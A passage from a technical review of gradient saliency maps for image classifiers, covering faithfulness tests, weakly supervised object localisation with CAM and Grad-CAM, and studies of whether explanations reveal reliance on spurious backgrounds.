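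They propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, or ranking pixels by magnitude. They also tried retraining only the network's last layer, to stay closer to the network being explained. The table shows the accuracy with 10% of the pixels left, first for the plain gradient and then for a random ranking. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNet for STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs.

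| Test | Better if | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 90%, retrain fully | Lower | 88.9 / 78.6 | 74.1 / 63.3 | 62.2 / 60.2 |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain fully | Higher | 94.4 / 78.6 | 72.6 / 63.3 | 60.4 / 60.2 |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain the last layer | Higher | 59.2 / 32.9 | 19.8 / 19.1 | 19.2 / 15.3 |
| Remove the top 90% by magnitude, retrain the last layer | Lower | 22.1 / 32.9 | 20.0 / 19.1 | 13.2 / 15.3 |

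The first three rows use signed gradients. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher with the most negative tenth of the pixels (first row) or the most positive tenth (second row) than with a random tenth. This fits the view that a large derivative of either sign marks an informative pixel, and it shows why ROAR is an unfair test of signed gradients. The last row is closest to a test of the gradient map because it ignores the sign. There, the gradient ranking beat the random ranking clearly on MNIST and narrowly on STL-10, but did not beat it on CIFAR-10. Ignoring the sign therefore helps the gradient do better in this test, but does not make it reliable on photographs.

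In tests with known ground truth, the tester decides in advance which pixels should matter. In one such test, researchers trained a network with a backdoor, so that it output a chosen class whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. In one example, they followed the network as it learned this, and the share of the square covered by the plain gradient's brightest pixels rose almost in step with the probability of the chosen class (a correlation of 0.979). In another, they showed a trained network more and more of the square. The probability rose, but the gradient's coverage tended to fall (a correlation of −0.880), possibly because of saturation.

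In a small 2026 study, Katakam also compared the plain gradient with random maps on rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects. A ResNet-18 trained to identify the dominant material reached 91.5% accuracy. The brightest pixel fell on an object in 28% of the gradient maps and 16% of the random ones, though the gradient maps overlapped the objects slightly less well overall. The deletion test gave both kinds of map the same score, 0.479, so it did not reflect the difference in where the brightest pixels fell. On the easiest of the 8-by-8-pixel tasks, where the shape was brighter than its surroundings, the brightest pixel was on the shape in 67% of the gradient maps and 9% of the random ones.

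There is little evidence on current architectures. Cai and colleagues ran their last-layer tests on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer. Integrated gradients had done best on the smaller networks, but on the Swin Transformer it was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. This agrees with what Nishankar and colleagues found for transformers, but it doesn't test feature leakage. None of these later comparisons repeats DiffROAR or BlockMNIST on a vision transformer, so we don't know whether ordinary transformers have the same problem as the 2021 ResNets. Shah and colleagues published their code and data, and training a small transformer on BlockMNIST would be a good first test because it needs little compute.

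## From saliency map to object outline

Simonyan and colleagues outlined objects using the gradient maps of a network trained only on image labels, without boxes or outlines. Researchers call this weakly supervised localisation. It is appealing because naming the object in a photograph takes much less work than drawing around it.

### Why image labels give a rough outline

The label "goose" applies to a whole photograph and doesn't show where the goose is. But over thousands of photographs, the geese look alike while the lawns, ponds and skies vary, so the features that best predict the label mostly belong to geese. Convolutional layers compute these features position by position, so the score remains linked to particular places in the image. The "goose" score therefore tends to be more sensitive to pixels on the bird, though the saliency map still has the noise and leakage described above.

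*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh et al., 2020) treats the image as a bag of small patches. The label indicates only that at least one patch shows the object, so training rewards the network for finding some informative patches but not for finding all of them. If the head is enough to recognise a goose, the loss can be low even if the network doesn't respond to the wings. Thresholding the map (keeping every pixel above a chosen brightness) may then select only the head. A lower threshold may add the wings, but also any equally bright part of the background.

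Sometimes no threshold separates the object from the background, even if we know exactly how strongly each patch predicts the class. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on a lake. Suppose an image has a 95% chance of being labelled "duck" if a patch shows a duck's head, 60% if it shows water, and 40% if it shows a duck's feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that a threshold can work only if every part of the object predicts the class at least as strongly as every part of the background. One remedy is to add photographs of lakes without ducks to the training data, which makes water a weaker sign of a duck.

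### Extending the map with colour

Simonyan and colleagues expected their maps to miss parts of the object, so they used colour to fill in the rest. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient map for one class.
2. Take the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, which are the brightest 5%, and fit a foreground model to their colours in the photograph.
3. Fit a background model to the colours of the pixels below the 30% quantile.
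4. Use an algorithm called GraphCut to label every pixel as foreground or background.
5. Keep the largest connected region of foreground as the object's mask and draw the tightest box around it.

Both colour models are Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped distributions. For a goose, one distribution might cover the white feathers and another the orange beak. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 2,500 pixels determine the foreground model, 15,000 determine the background model, and the other 32,600 influence neither.

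GraphCut looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_p -\log P(\text{colour}_p \mid L_p) \;+\; \sum_{(p,q)} V_{pq}\,\mathbf{1}(L_p \neq L_q)$$

Here $L_p$ is the label of pixel $p$. The first sum penalises each pixel whose colour is unlikely under the model for its label. The second adds a penalty $V_{pq}$ for each pair of neighbours with different labels. This penalty is usually larger if their colours are similar, so the outline tends to follow edges in the photograph. Suppose a pixel's own penalty is 2 as foreground and 1 as background, and its four neighbours are all foreground. If each disagreement adds 0.5, labelling the pixel background gives a total of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, compared with 2 for foreground, so foreground is better. The algorithm represents the pixels as nodes in a network, with one extra node for the foreground and one for the background, and links weighted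 by these penalties. It then finds the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal disconnects the two extra nodes. With only two labels, this gives the exact minimum.

The fixed quantiles suit some objects better than others. In the object-detection images described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), sunglasses cover 1.3% of the image on average. For an object of that size, at least three-quarters of the pixels used for the foreground model lie outside it, even with a perfect gradient map. Simonyan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the quantiles.

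### What counted as an error in the 2013 contest

The usual measure of how well two regions match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a method selects 6 pixels, 5 of which lie on an object of 10 pixels. The regions share 5 pixels and together cover 6 + 10 − 5 = 11, so the IoU is 5/11, or about 0.45. Most of the selected pixels are correct, but the score is low because the selection misses half the object. If a colour model then adds 4 more of the object's pixels, the IoU rises to 9/11, or about 0.82.

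In the 2013 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC-2013), each entry could make five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. An image counted as correct if at least one guess named the labelled class and its box had an IoU above 0.5 with the box around any object of that class. Simonyan and colleagues ran their procedure for the network's five highest-scoring classes and got a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% on the test images. The winner, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The group's own 2012 entry, also trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

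Beating a supervised method without training on boxes was impressive, but that method, the 2012 entry, used hand-designed image features instead of a deep network, so some of the improvement may come from naming the class correctly more often rather than from better boxes. The error rate also doesn't measure the quality of the outlines. A ragged mask gets full credit if its outermost pixels are in the right places, and a box around the whole photograph is correct whenever the object's box fills more than half of it.

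### What the gradient contributed and what colour added

The gradient supplies the object's class and approximate location. Without it, GraphCut would have no basis for outlining the goose rather than the boat beside it. The colour models determine most of the object's extent, since they label the 65% of pixels that neither model was fitted to. They work well for a white goose on green grass but badly for a brown duck on a muddy bank. If the brightest pixels in the saliency map include water, as they might in Choe and colleagues' example, the colour models can cause the rest of the lake to be labelled as part of the object.

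Simonyan and colleagues give no error rate for the gradient without colour segmentation, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the 46.4% error. That figure measures the whole procedure, so citing it as the accuracy of gradient maps would be a mistake.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Later methods got better boxes by using feature maps from deep in the network instead of pixel gradients. Class activation mapping (CAM), introduced by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, requires a network that reduces each of its last feature maps to a single number, by averaging or adding up its values, and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these numbers. Applying the weights at each position first, and then adding up over the positions, gives the same scores. If $F_k(p)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position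 $p$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, then

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,F_k(p), \qquad S_c = \sum_p M_c(p)$$

The values of the map $M_c$ add up to the class score, so each value shows how much its position contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to changes there. For the modified VGG network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so it becomes a smooth blob when enlarged. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region, without using a colour model.

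Localisation depends on both the map's resolution and the pooling method. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, had a localisation error of 49.3%. Modifying it to produce maps of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7 lowered the error to 43.0% but made classification slightly less accurate. Replacing average pooling with max pooling in the modified network raised the error to 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that an average rises with every part of the object the network finds, whereas a maximum depends only on the part with the strongest response.

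CAM's disadvantage is that most networks need to be modified and retrained. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, avoids this by using gradients to find the weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is a feature map of a late convolutional layer and $Z$ is the number of its cells. Suppose two feature maps have the values (4, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 1), with average gradients of 0.5 and −1. Their weighted sum is (2, −3, 1, −1), and the ReLU turns it into (2, 0, 1, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the negative regions, which count against the class, improves localisation. In a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor.

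The table compares these methods with the pixel gradient on ImageNet's validation images. The gradient rows include colour segmentation, while the others use only a threshold. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, is the share of images with a correct box among those whose class was in the top five predictions.

| Method and network | Top-5 localisation error | Top-5 classification error | Correct box if class is correct |
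|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient, AlexNet | 52.6% | 19.5% | 59% |
| CAM, modified AlexNet | 52.2% | 26.3% | 65% |
| Pixel gradient, GoogLeNet | 50.6% | 11.3% | 56% |
| CAM, modified GoogLeNet | 43.0% | 13.2% | 66% |
| Pixel gradient, VGG-16 | 51.5% | 10.9% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 46.4% | 10.9% | 60% |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 45.1% | 12.2% | 62% |

CAM and Grad-CAM gave better boxes than the gradient on every network, even though the gradient method also used colour. Thresholding a pixel gradient leaves scattered specks, while thresholding a coarse map usually leaves a connected region. The gradient's boxes were no better in the more accurate networks. Those from GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were also worse here than those from Simonyan and colleagues' older network in the contest. The contest result was on the test images, but Zhou and colleagues got almost the same error for their own GoogLeNet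 on both sets (43.0% and 42.9%), so the difference probably comes from how each group implemented the method.

### Hidden boxes and segmentation models

Choe and colleagues found that researchers had often used images with known boxes, sometimes the test images themselves, to choose thresholds and other settings for methods described as weakly supervised. Published top-1 accuracy on ImageNet had risen from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% for later methods. But when Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of boxes and gave each its own best threshold, the five newer methods were not much better than CAM.

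In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) report that performance fell significantly when they tuned without any boxes, selecting models by class labels alone and deriving thresholds from the image. Tuning on automatically generated boxes instead brought performance back to a comparable level.

Choe and colleagues also trained a model directly on the boxes that other methods used for tuning. With ten boxed images per class, this baseline outperformed all the weakly supervised methods on ImageNet. Anyone who needs outlines is therefore probably better off drawing a few and training on them.

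Current segmentation models learn from large numbers of outlines. Birchfield covers several, including U-Net, which assigns a class to every pixel, and Mask R-CNN, which draws a separate mask for each object. Researchers usually evaluate such models by mask overlap, so their results aren't directly comparable with the contest's error rates for boxes. But training with boxes already made a large difference in the older contests. Zhou and colleagues report a test error of 26.7% for GoogLeNet trained with boxes, against 42.9% for their version trained without them. Gradient maps are no longer a competitive way to outline objects, but they remain of interest for what they might reveal about the classifier.

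### Larger models and expert outlines

Many researchers still judge explanations by their overlap with an outline. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026) tested whether larger models do better by this standard. It compared 11 models with 6.9 million to 302.8 million weights: five ResNets, four DenseNets (another type of convolutional network) and two vision transformers. The five explanation methods included the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Of the three datasets, one has outlines of cats and dogs, and the other two consist of chest X-rays on which clinicians had outlined COVID-19 infections or pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The study trained each model three times and generated explanations for 200 test images each time.

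The study found no significant difference in 48 of 90 comparisons between models of different sizes. The largest model scored highest in only 11, and smaller models matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small. Pretraining on other images helped in 15 of 60 comparisons, did not help in another 15, and made no significant difference in the rest.

Relevance rank accuracy, one of the study's two measures, is the share of the map's top K pixels that fall inside the object's outline, where K is the number of pixels inside the outline. A random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image that lies inside the outline, so the scores are meaningful only when compared with that fraction. The ranges below cover all the models whose training converged.

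| Dataset | Outline's share of image | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 32.0–36.7% | 32.8–35.8% | 31.3–45.8% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 24.7–29.6% | 20.1–23.5% | 19.5–32.3% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 1.4–3.3% | 1.8–3.2% | 0.9–2.4% |

Without a colour model, the plain gradient did only slightly better than chance on the pet images. Grad-CAM beat it there for every convolutional network but did worse for both transformers. On the COVID-19 images, the plain gradient beat Grad-CAM for eight of the ten models, so Grad-CAM's advantage in the ImageNet contest doesn't hold for every kind of image.

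The second measure, dual-polarity precision, is uninformative for gradients. It averages the share of positive values inside the outline and the share of negative values outside it. If positive and negative derivatives mix evenly, with a share $f$ of each inside the outline, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f + (1 - f)\big) = 0.5$$

The result is 0.5 whether the map concentrates on the dog or the lawn. The plain gradient scored between 0.495 and 0.500 on every model and dataset, which matches this formula. These scores also show that the study kept the sign of the derivatives. If it kept the sign for the ranking too, the usual unsigned map might have scored differently, as in ROAR.

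The pneumothorax results are the most worrying for medical use. Most of the models detected the condition fairly well, and the better ones scored a random X-ray with pneumothorax above a random one without it about 86% of the time. Yet no method placed more than a few percent of its top-ranked pixels inside the clinicians' outlines. According to the study, the models may rely on cues elsewhere in the image, but the outlines are also so small that the measure is sensitive to slight errors in position.

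### Why overlap is a poor test of faithfulness

A third possible explanation is that the models did use the outlined area and the maps failed to show it. An overlap score can't distinguish these cases because it depends on both which pixels the classifier uses and whether the map shows them correctly.

Suppose a classifier recognises ducks entirely by the water around them. A faithful map highlights the water and leaves the duck dark, so its IoU with the duck is close to zero. A map that highlights the duck gets a high score but hides the classifier's reliance on water. The overlap test therefore scores the wrong map higher for the kind of classifier that users most need to find out about. The mask from a good segmentation model would score higher still, although it was made without any access to the classifier.

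A map can also overlap the object closely when the classifier relies on the wrong features of that object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in image-search results, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender to classify people. Those regions lie on the person, so highlighting them would raise the map's score in an overlap test. After the group balanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

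Measuring faithfulness separately can change the ranking of methods. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the score changed, and correlated the changes with each method's map. c-MWP, an older method, produced by far the worst boxes on ImageNet, with an error of 63.0%, but its correlation of 0.220 was slightly higher than CAM's 0.208. Grad-CAM's was 0.254. All of these correlations are low, and covering patches creates unfamiliar images, so this ranking isn't definitive either.

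Overlap with the object's outline is a fair test of a saliency map only when we have independent evidence of which pixels the classifier uses. BlockMNIST provides such evidence, because blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. For an ordinary photograph of a duck, someone would first have to change the water and check whether the "duck" score changes.

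## Finding out whether a classifier relies on the background

In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier that relied on the background. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

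They then tested whether people would notice. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing an explanation for each image, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

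The explanations came from LIME, not from gradients. LIME divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. It tests the effect of removing whole patches of snow, while a gradient map covers only tiny changes to the pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues thought gradients were hard to interpret for confident predictions because they are close to zero. The gradient of the probability is close to zero in these cases, but the gradient of the class score is not necessarily.

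The experiment was small and had no control group, so some students may have thought of the snow just because they were looking at the same pictures again. It also didn't include a reliable classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered trust in that too.

### Bright backgrounds and misleading totals

Snow is a spurious feature here, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. If the "wolf" score depends on snow, small changes to the snow will often change the score, and the snow will be bright in the gradient map. Someone who expected the animal to be bright would have a reason to investigate.

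However, the snow may be dark in the map even though the classifier relies on it, because the score has saturated. Noise or feature leakage from other training images may also make the snow bright when the prediction doesn't depend on it.

Adding up the brightness over the whole background creates another problem, because backgrounds are usually large. Take a photograph in which the background covers 80% of the pixels and has 60% of the total saliency. It seems to matter more than the object, but dividing each share of the saliency by the share of the pixels gives

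$$\text{background: } \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75, \qquad \text{object: } \frac{0.4}{0.2} = 2.0$$

A uniformly grey map would give 1 for both. The average object pixel is therefore about 2.7 times as bright as the average background pixel, and the background's total is large because the background covers many pixels.

The total saliency of the background measures how far slight changes to all of it could move the score, as in an adversarial attack, while the average per pixel measures how sensitive the score is to a typical background pixel. Neither number predicts whether replacing snow with grass would turn "wolf" into "husky", because that is a large change.

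Both numbers are easier to interpret next to those of a comparable network that doesn't use the background. Noise gives every background some saliency, so a share of 60% is suspicious only if that network's share is clearly lower.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether gradient maps and other attribution methods can reveal that a classifier relies on a planted background. They pasted every bird in their dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs. When they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, it still chose the matching class 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

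They then used SSIM, an index of visual similarity, to compare each method's maps with two reference masks on 190 images. One mask is white on the whole background and black on the animal. The other is this mask multiplied by the map that the same method produces for the background alone, since the network may use only parts of the sky or the forest.

The gradient map had an average SSIM of 0.62 with the plain mask and 0.83 with the weighted one. Random noise scored very close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested can identify a spurious background.

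The 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method's own output is part of the mask. A method can score well just by giving similar maps for the background with and without the animal, even if those maps are poor. VarGrad, the SmoothGrad variant that uses the variance of the noisy gradients, had the highest score on the weighted mask, 0.98, but only 0.075 on the plain one. The 0.62 doesn't have this problem, but without a comparison with a network that ignores the background, we can't tell how much of the similarity is due to this network's reliance on sky and bamboo.

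Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. This part of the study used a different network, a ResNet-50 that recognises ten breeds of dog. The training images for its faulty version showed each breed against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

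Participants who saw gradient maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 (average 3.88) and the one that had learned the backgrounds a median of 2 (average 2.35). Most participants who rated the faulty network said that the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some people recommended the faulty network.

SmoothGrad gave the same medians as the plain gradient, but integrated gradients gave a median of 3 for both networks. Its average was slightly higher for the faulty network (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81).

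Participants rejected other faulty networks much more firmly. A network trained on random labels got a median rating of 1 with gradient maps, but participants said they had judged it mainly by its wrong predictions. The network that had learned the backgrounds was tested on images with the same backgrounds, so its predictions probably looked fine. Participants had only the maps to judge it by, and many hesitated. A spurious feature like this is hard to catch because it causes no visible errors until the backgrounds change.

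### When nobody knows what to look for

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

The study used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development ("bone age") from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. For each task, the group added a spurious feature (a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

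To check that the networks used these features, they added a feature to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the class the feature accompanied in training. They then counted how many predictions changed to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% changed and "normal" if fewer than 10% changed for every class and all three features. This check is better than testing on backgrounds alone because the object or bone is still in the picture, so the prediction changes only if the feature overrides it.

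They then used SSIM to compare maps in several ways. When the user already suspects the tag, the known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map for a tagged image with a mask that is bright only on the tag. When the user does not suspect the tag, the cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for images without the tag. If these maps look alike, the user cannot detect the problem from them. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for tagged images, and a variant compares the normal network's map with the tag mask. High values mean that a normal network could appear to rely on the tag.

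The table shows the results for the plain gradient and the tag.

| Measure | Better if | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | High | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| False alarm, between networks | Low | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm, against the tag mask | Low | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. By this standard, the gradient map shows a known tag. But the normal networks' maps resemble the tag mask nearly as much, and on the dog images their similarity to it is higher (0.76) than that of maps from the networks that use the tag (0.71). One possible reason is feature leakage. Another is that the mask is black almost everywhere, so any mostly dark map will match it over much of the image.

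The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret than the paper's conclusion suggests. A value of 0.37 is weak similarity, so the two networks' maps differ. But the difference may mean little, since two normal networks trained separately could also have noisy maps that differ this much. An engineer who has only one network also has no second map to compare, so she would have to notice something wrong in the map for an ordinary, untagged X-ray.

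A high score for a known signal isn't enough, as the results for guided backpropagation show. On bone age, it scored 0.81 for the known tag, better than the gradient. But it also scored 0.75 on the cause-for-concern measure, meaning that its maps for untagged images looked much the same whether or not the network relied on the tag.

All the methods did badly with blur. The gradient's known-signal value on bone age was 0.21 for blur, compared with 0.65 for the tag. The exact size of this failure is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.70 for what looks like a similar comparison. Blur can also be expected to cause trouble more generally, because it is a property of a region rather than an object in a particular place, like a tag. Even if a map highlighted the whole background, it wouldn't show whether the network was responding to the blur, the colour or the objects there.

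The paper also reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It tested SmoothGrad but not the plain gradient. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, that the network might rely on a spurious feature. For networks that did rely on one, the median rating on the same five-point scale was 3 with SmoothGrad, with or without the warning, and 4 with predictions alone. SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median was 2 only when participants received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

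### Why the two studies disagree

The measurements in the two papers are closer than the titles suggest. The gradient map's similarity to the plain background mask was 0.62 in 2020, and its similarity to the tag mask was between 0.51 and 0.71 in 2022. The researchers differed mainly in what they assumed about the user. The 2020 test used images that contained the planted background and compared the maps with a mask of it, which only someone who already knows what to look for can do. The 2022 study added images without the feature, features that are hard to see, and normal networks to check for false alarms.

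Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a network relies on a visible feature if the user knows the feature in advance. For gradient maps, they advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected feature, for the class that the feature makes more likely.

People don't always need to know the feature in advance, though. Nobody had told Ribeiro and colleagues' students about the snow, but they saw pictures that contained it, along with two revealing mistakes by the classifier, and snow is easy to recognise and name. A rare feature is much easier to miss. If a tag appears in 2% of X-rays and an engineer looks at maps for 20 chosen at random, there is a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) that none has the tag.

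### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the measures in the 2022 study. They computed the same SSIM values for explanations made of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as an ideal explanation's score of 1.

This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found that the SSIM of two random images is close to zero. The scale of the noise may explain it. For two unrelated maps with variance $v$, the pattern factor of the SSIM formula, with its small constant $d$, reduces to

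$$\frac{d}{d + 2v}$$

With $d = 0.0009$, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, a variance of 0.01 gives 0.04, but a variance of 0.00001 gives 0.98, so two faint, unrelated maps can count as nearly identical. An SSIM value therefore means little unless the study also reports the value for noise on the same scale.

Instead of comparing maps, Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier, the detector, to predict from an explanation whether the network being explained relied on a spurious feature. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on explanations from networks that were not used to train it. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and the noise explanations scored 0.51.

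For each spurious feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used 140 of these to train the detector and 60 to test it. The networks classified simple computer-generated shapes, and the features were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients as the explanation, the detector's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, it was just as accurate for images that had no spurious feature and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers could see nothing in the maps for those images that would have helped a person.

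This is good evidence that maps can contain information about a spurious feature that people fail to notice, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The detector learned from 70 networks with the fault it was supposed to find and 70 without it, so the feature was unknown only to a human viewer. The detector also outputs only a yes or no, so it doesn't identify the feature. The study tested integrated gradients on simple shapes, and the scores may differ for plain gradient maps of photographs.

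### Swapping the background

Someone who has access to the network can avoid much of this dispute by changing the background and running the network again. The gradient map is then useful for suggesting what to change:

1. Compute maps for many images of the class, including some that the network gets wrong, and look for regions outside the object that are often bright.
2. Turn the observation into a claim that an experiment could disprove, such as "snow raises the wolf score".
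3. Paste the same animals onto backgrounds typical of the other class. As a control, also paste them onto different backgrounds typical of their own class.
4. Measure how much the output changes and how many predictions change.

The control, moving the wolf from one snowy scene to another, is important because pasting leaves unnatural edges and lighting, which could affect the score by themselves. If this lowers the score as much as moving the wolf to grass, the loss of snow isn't what lowered it. Masking the background with grey is simpler, but it creates the kind of unfamiliar image that makes deletion tests unreliable. For a small feature such as a tag, adding it to images that lack it is easier and changes the rest of the picture less.

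The best measure is the log-odds or the difference between two scores, because neither changes when all the scores shift by the same amount. Testing every combination of animal and background also shows how their effects compare. The table gives invented log-odds of "wolf" against "husky", where positive values mean the classifier predicts "wolf".

| | Snow | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 3 | −1 |
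| Husky | 2 | −4 |

Replacing the snow with grass lowers the log-odds by 4 for the wolf and by 6 for the husky. Replacing the wolf with the husky lowers them by only 1 on snow and 3 on grass. The background determines all four predictions, although the classifier also distinguishes between the animals.

He and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats onto bedrooms, then tested it on other combinations of object and background.

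| Test images | Label follows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes on coasts, cats in bedrooms | Both | 96.65% |
| Cats on coasts, aeroplanes in bedrooms | Background | 64.55% |
| Objects without backgrounds | Object | 58.45% |
| Backgrounds without objects | Background | 90.10% |

In the second row, the swapped images are labeled by their background, so an accuracy of 64.55% means that the network classified about two-thirds of them by the background and the other third by the object. A network that relied only on the background would score close to 100%, and one that relied only on the object would score close to 0%. The last two rows also show that the background matters more, but they exaggerate the difference. The 90.10% alone might suggest that the network hardly used the objects.

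He and colleagues also measured how similar two kinds of map were to a mask of the background. For the same network, the SSIM was 0.25 for integrated gradients and 0.81 for a variant that adds noise to the image and squares the gradients. An auditor who used plain integrated gradients might never have suspected the background, so a map that looks fine is not a good reason to skip the swap.

Swapping the background tests only the backgrounds that someone thought to try, so a network that gives the same output on snow and grass may still rely on water. It also requires cutting out the object cleanly, which is easy for a dog but hard for a diffuse shadow on an X-ray. But a swap directly measures how the network's output changes, so nobody has to infer reliance on the background from a pattern of bright pixels.

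### Penalising gradients on the background

If the swap confirms the problem, the simplest remedy is to collect training images with more varied backgrounds. When that isn't possible, the gradient itself can become part of the training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask people to mark the pixels that should be irrelevant in each training image. The training loss then includes a penalty for any gradient on those pixels:

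$$\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log P_k(x_n)\Big)^2$$

Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $P_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unmarked images add nothing to the penalty, so people don't have to mark every image. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradient on irrelevant pixels but don't enlarge it on relevant ones, because nobody knows how large it should be there.

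The sum over classes has a useful effect. With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty works out as

$$\nabla(\log P_1 + \log P_2) = (P_2 - P_1)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

This gradient depends only on the difference between the scores. It stays large when the network is confident, unlike the gradient of the winning class's log-probability. But it vanishes when the two probabilities are equal, so the penalty has no effect on images about which the network is undecided.

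To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of every MNIST digit. In the training images, the shade of grey depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. A small fully connected network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when there were no squares. Gradient maps showed that the network was using the squares, and they report that penalising the gradient on the squares overcame the problem.

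They also made tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and the other about the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the networks learn the top-row rule instead, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training step included some marked images, 50 were enough.

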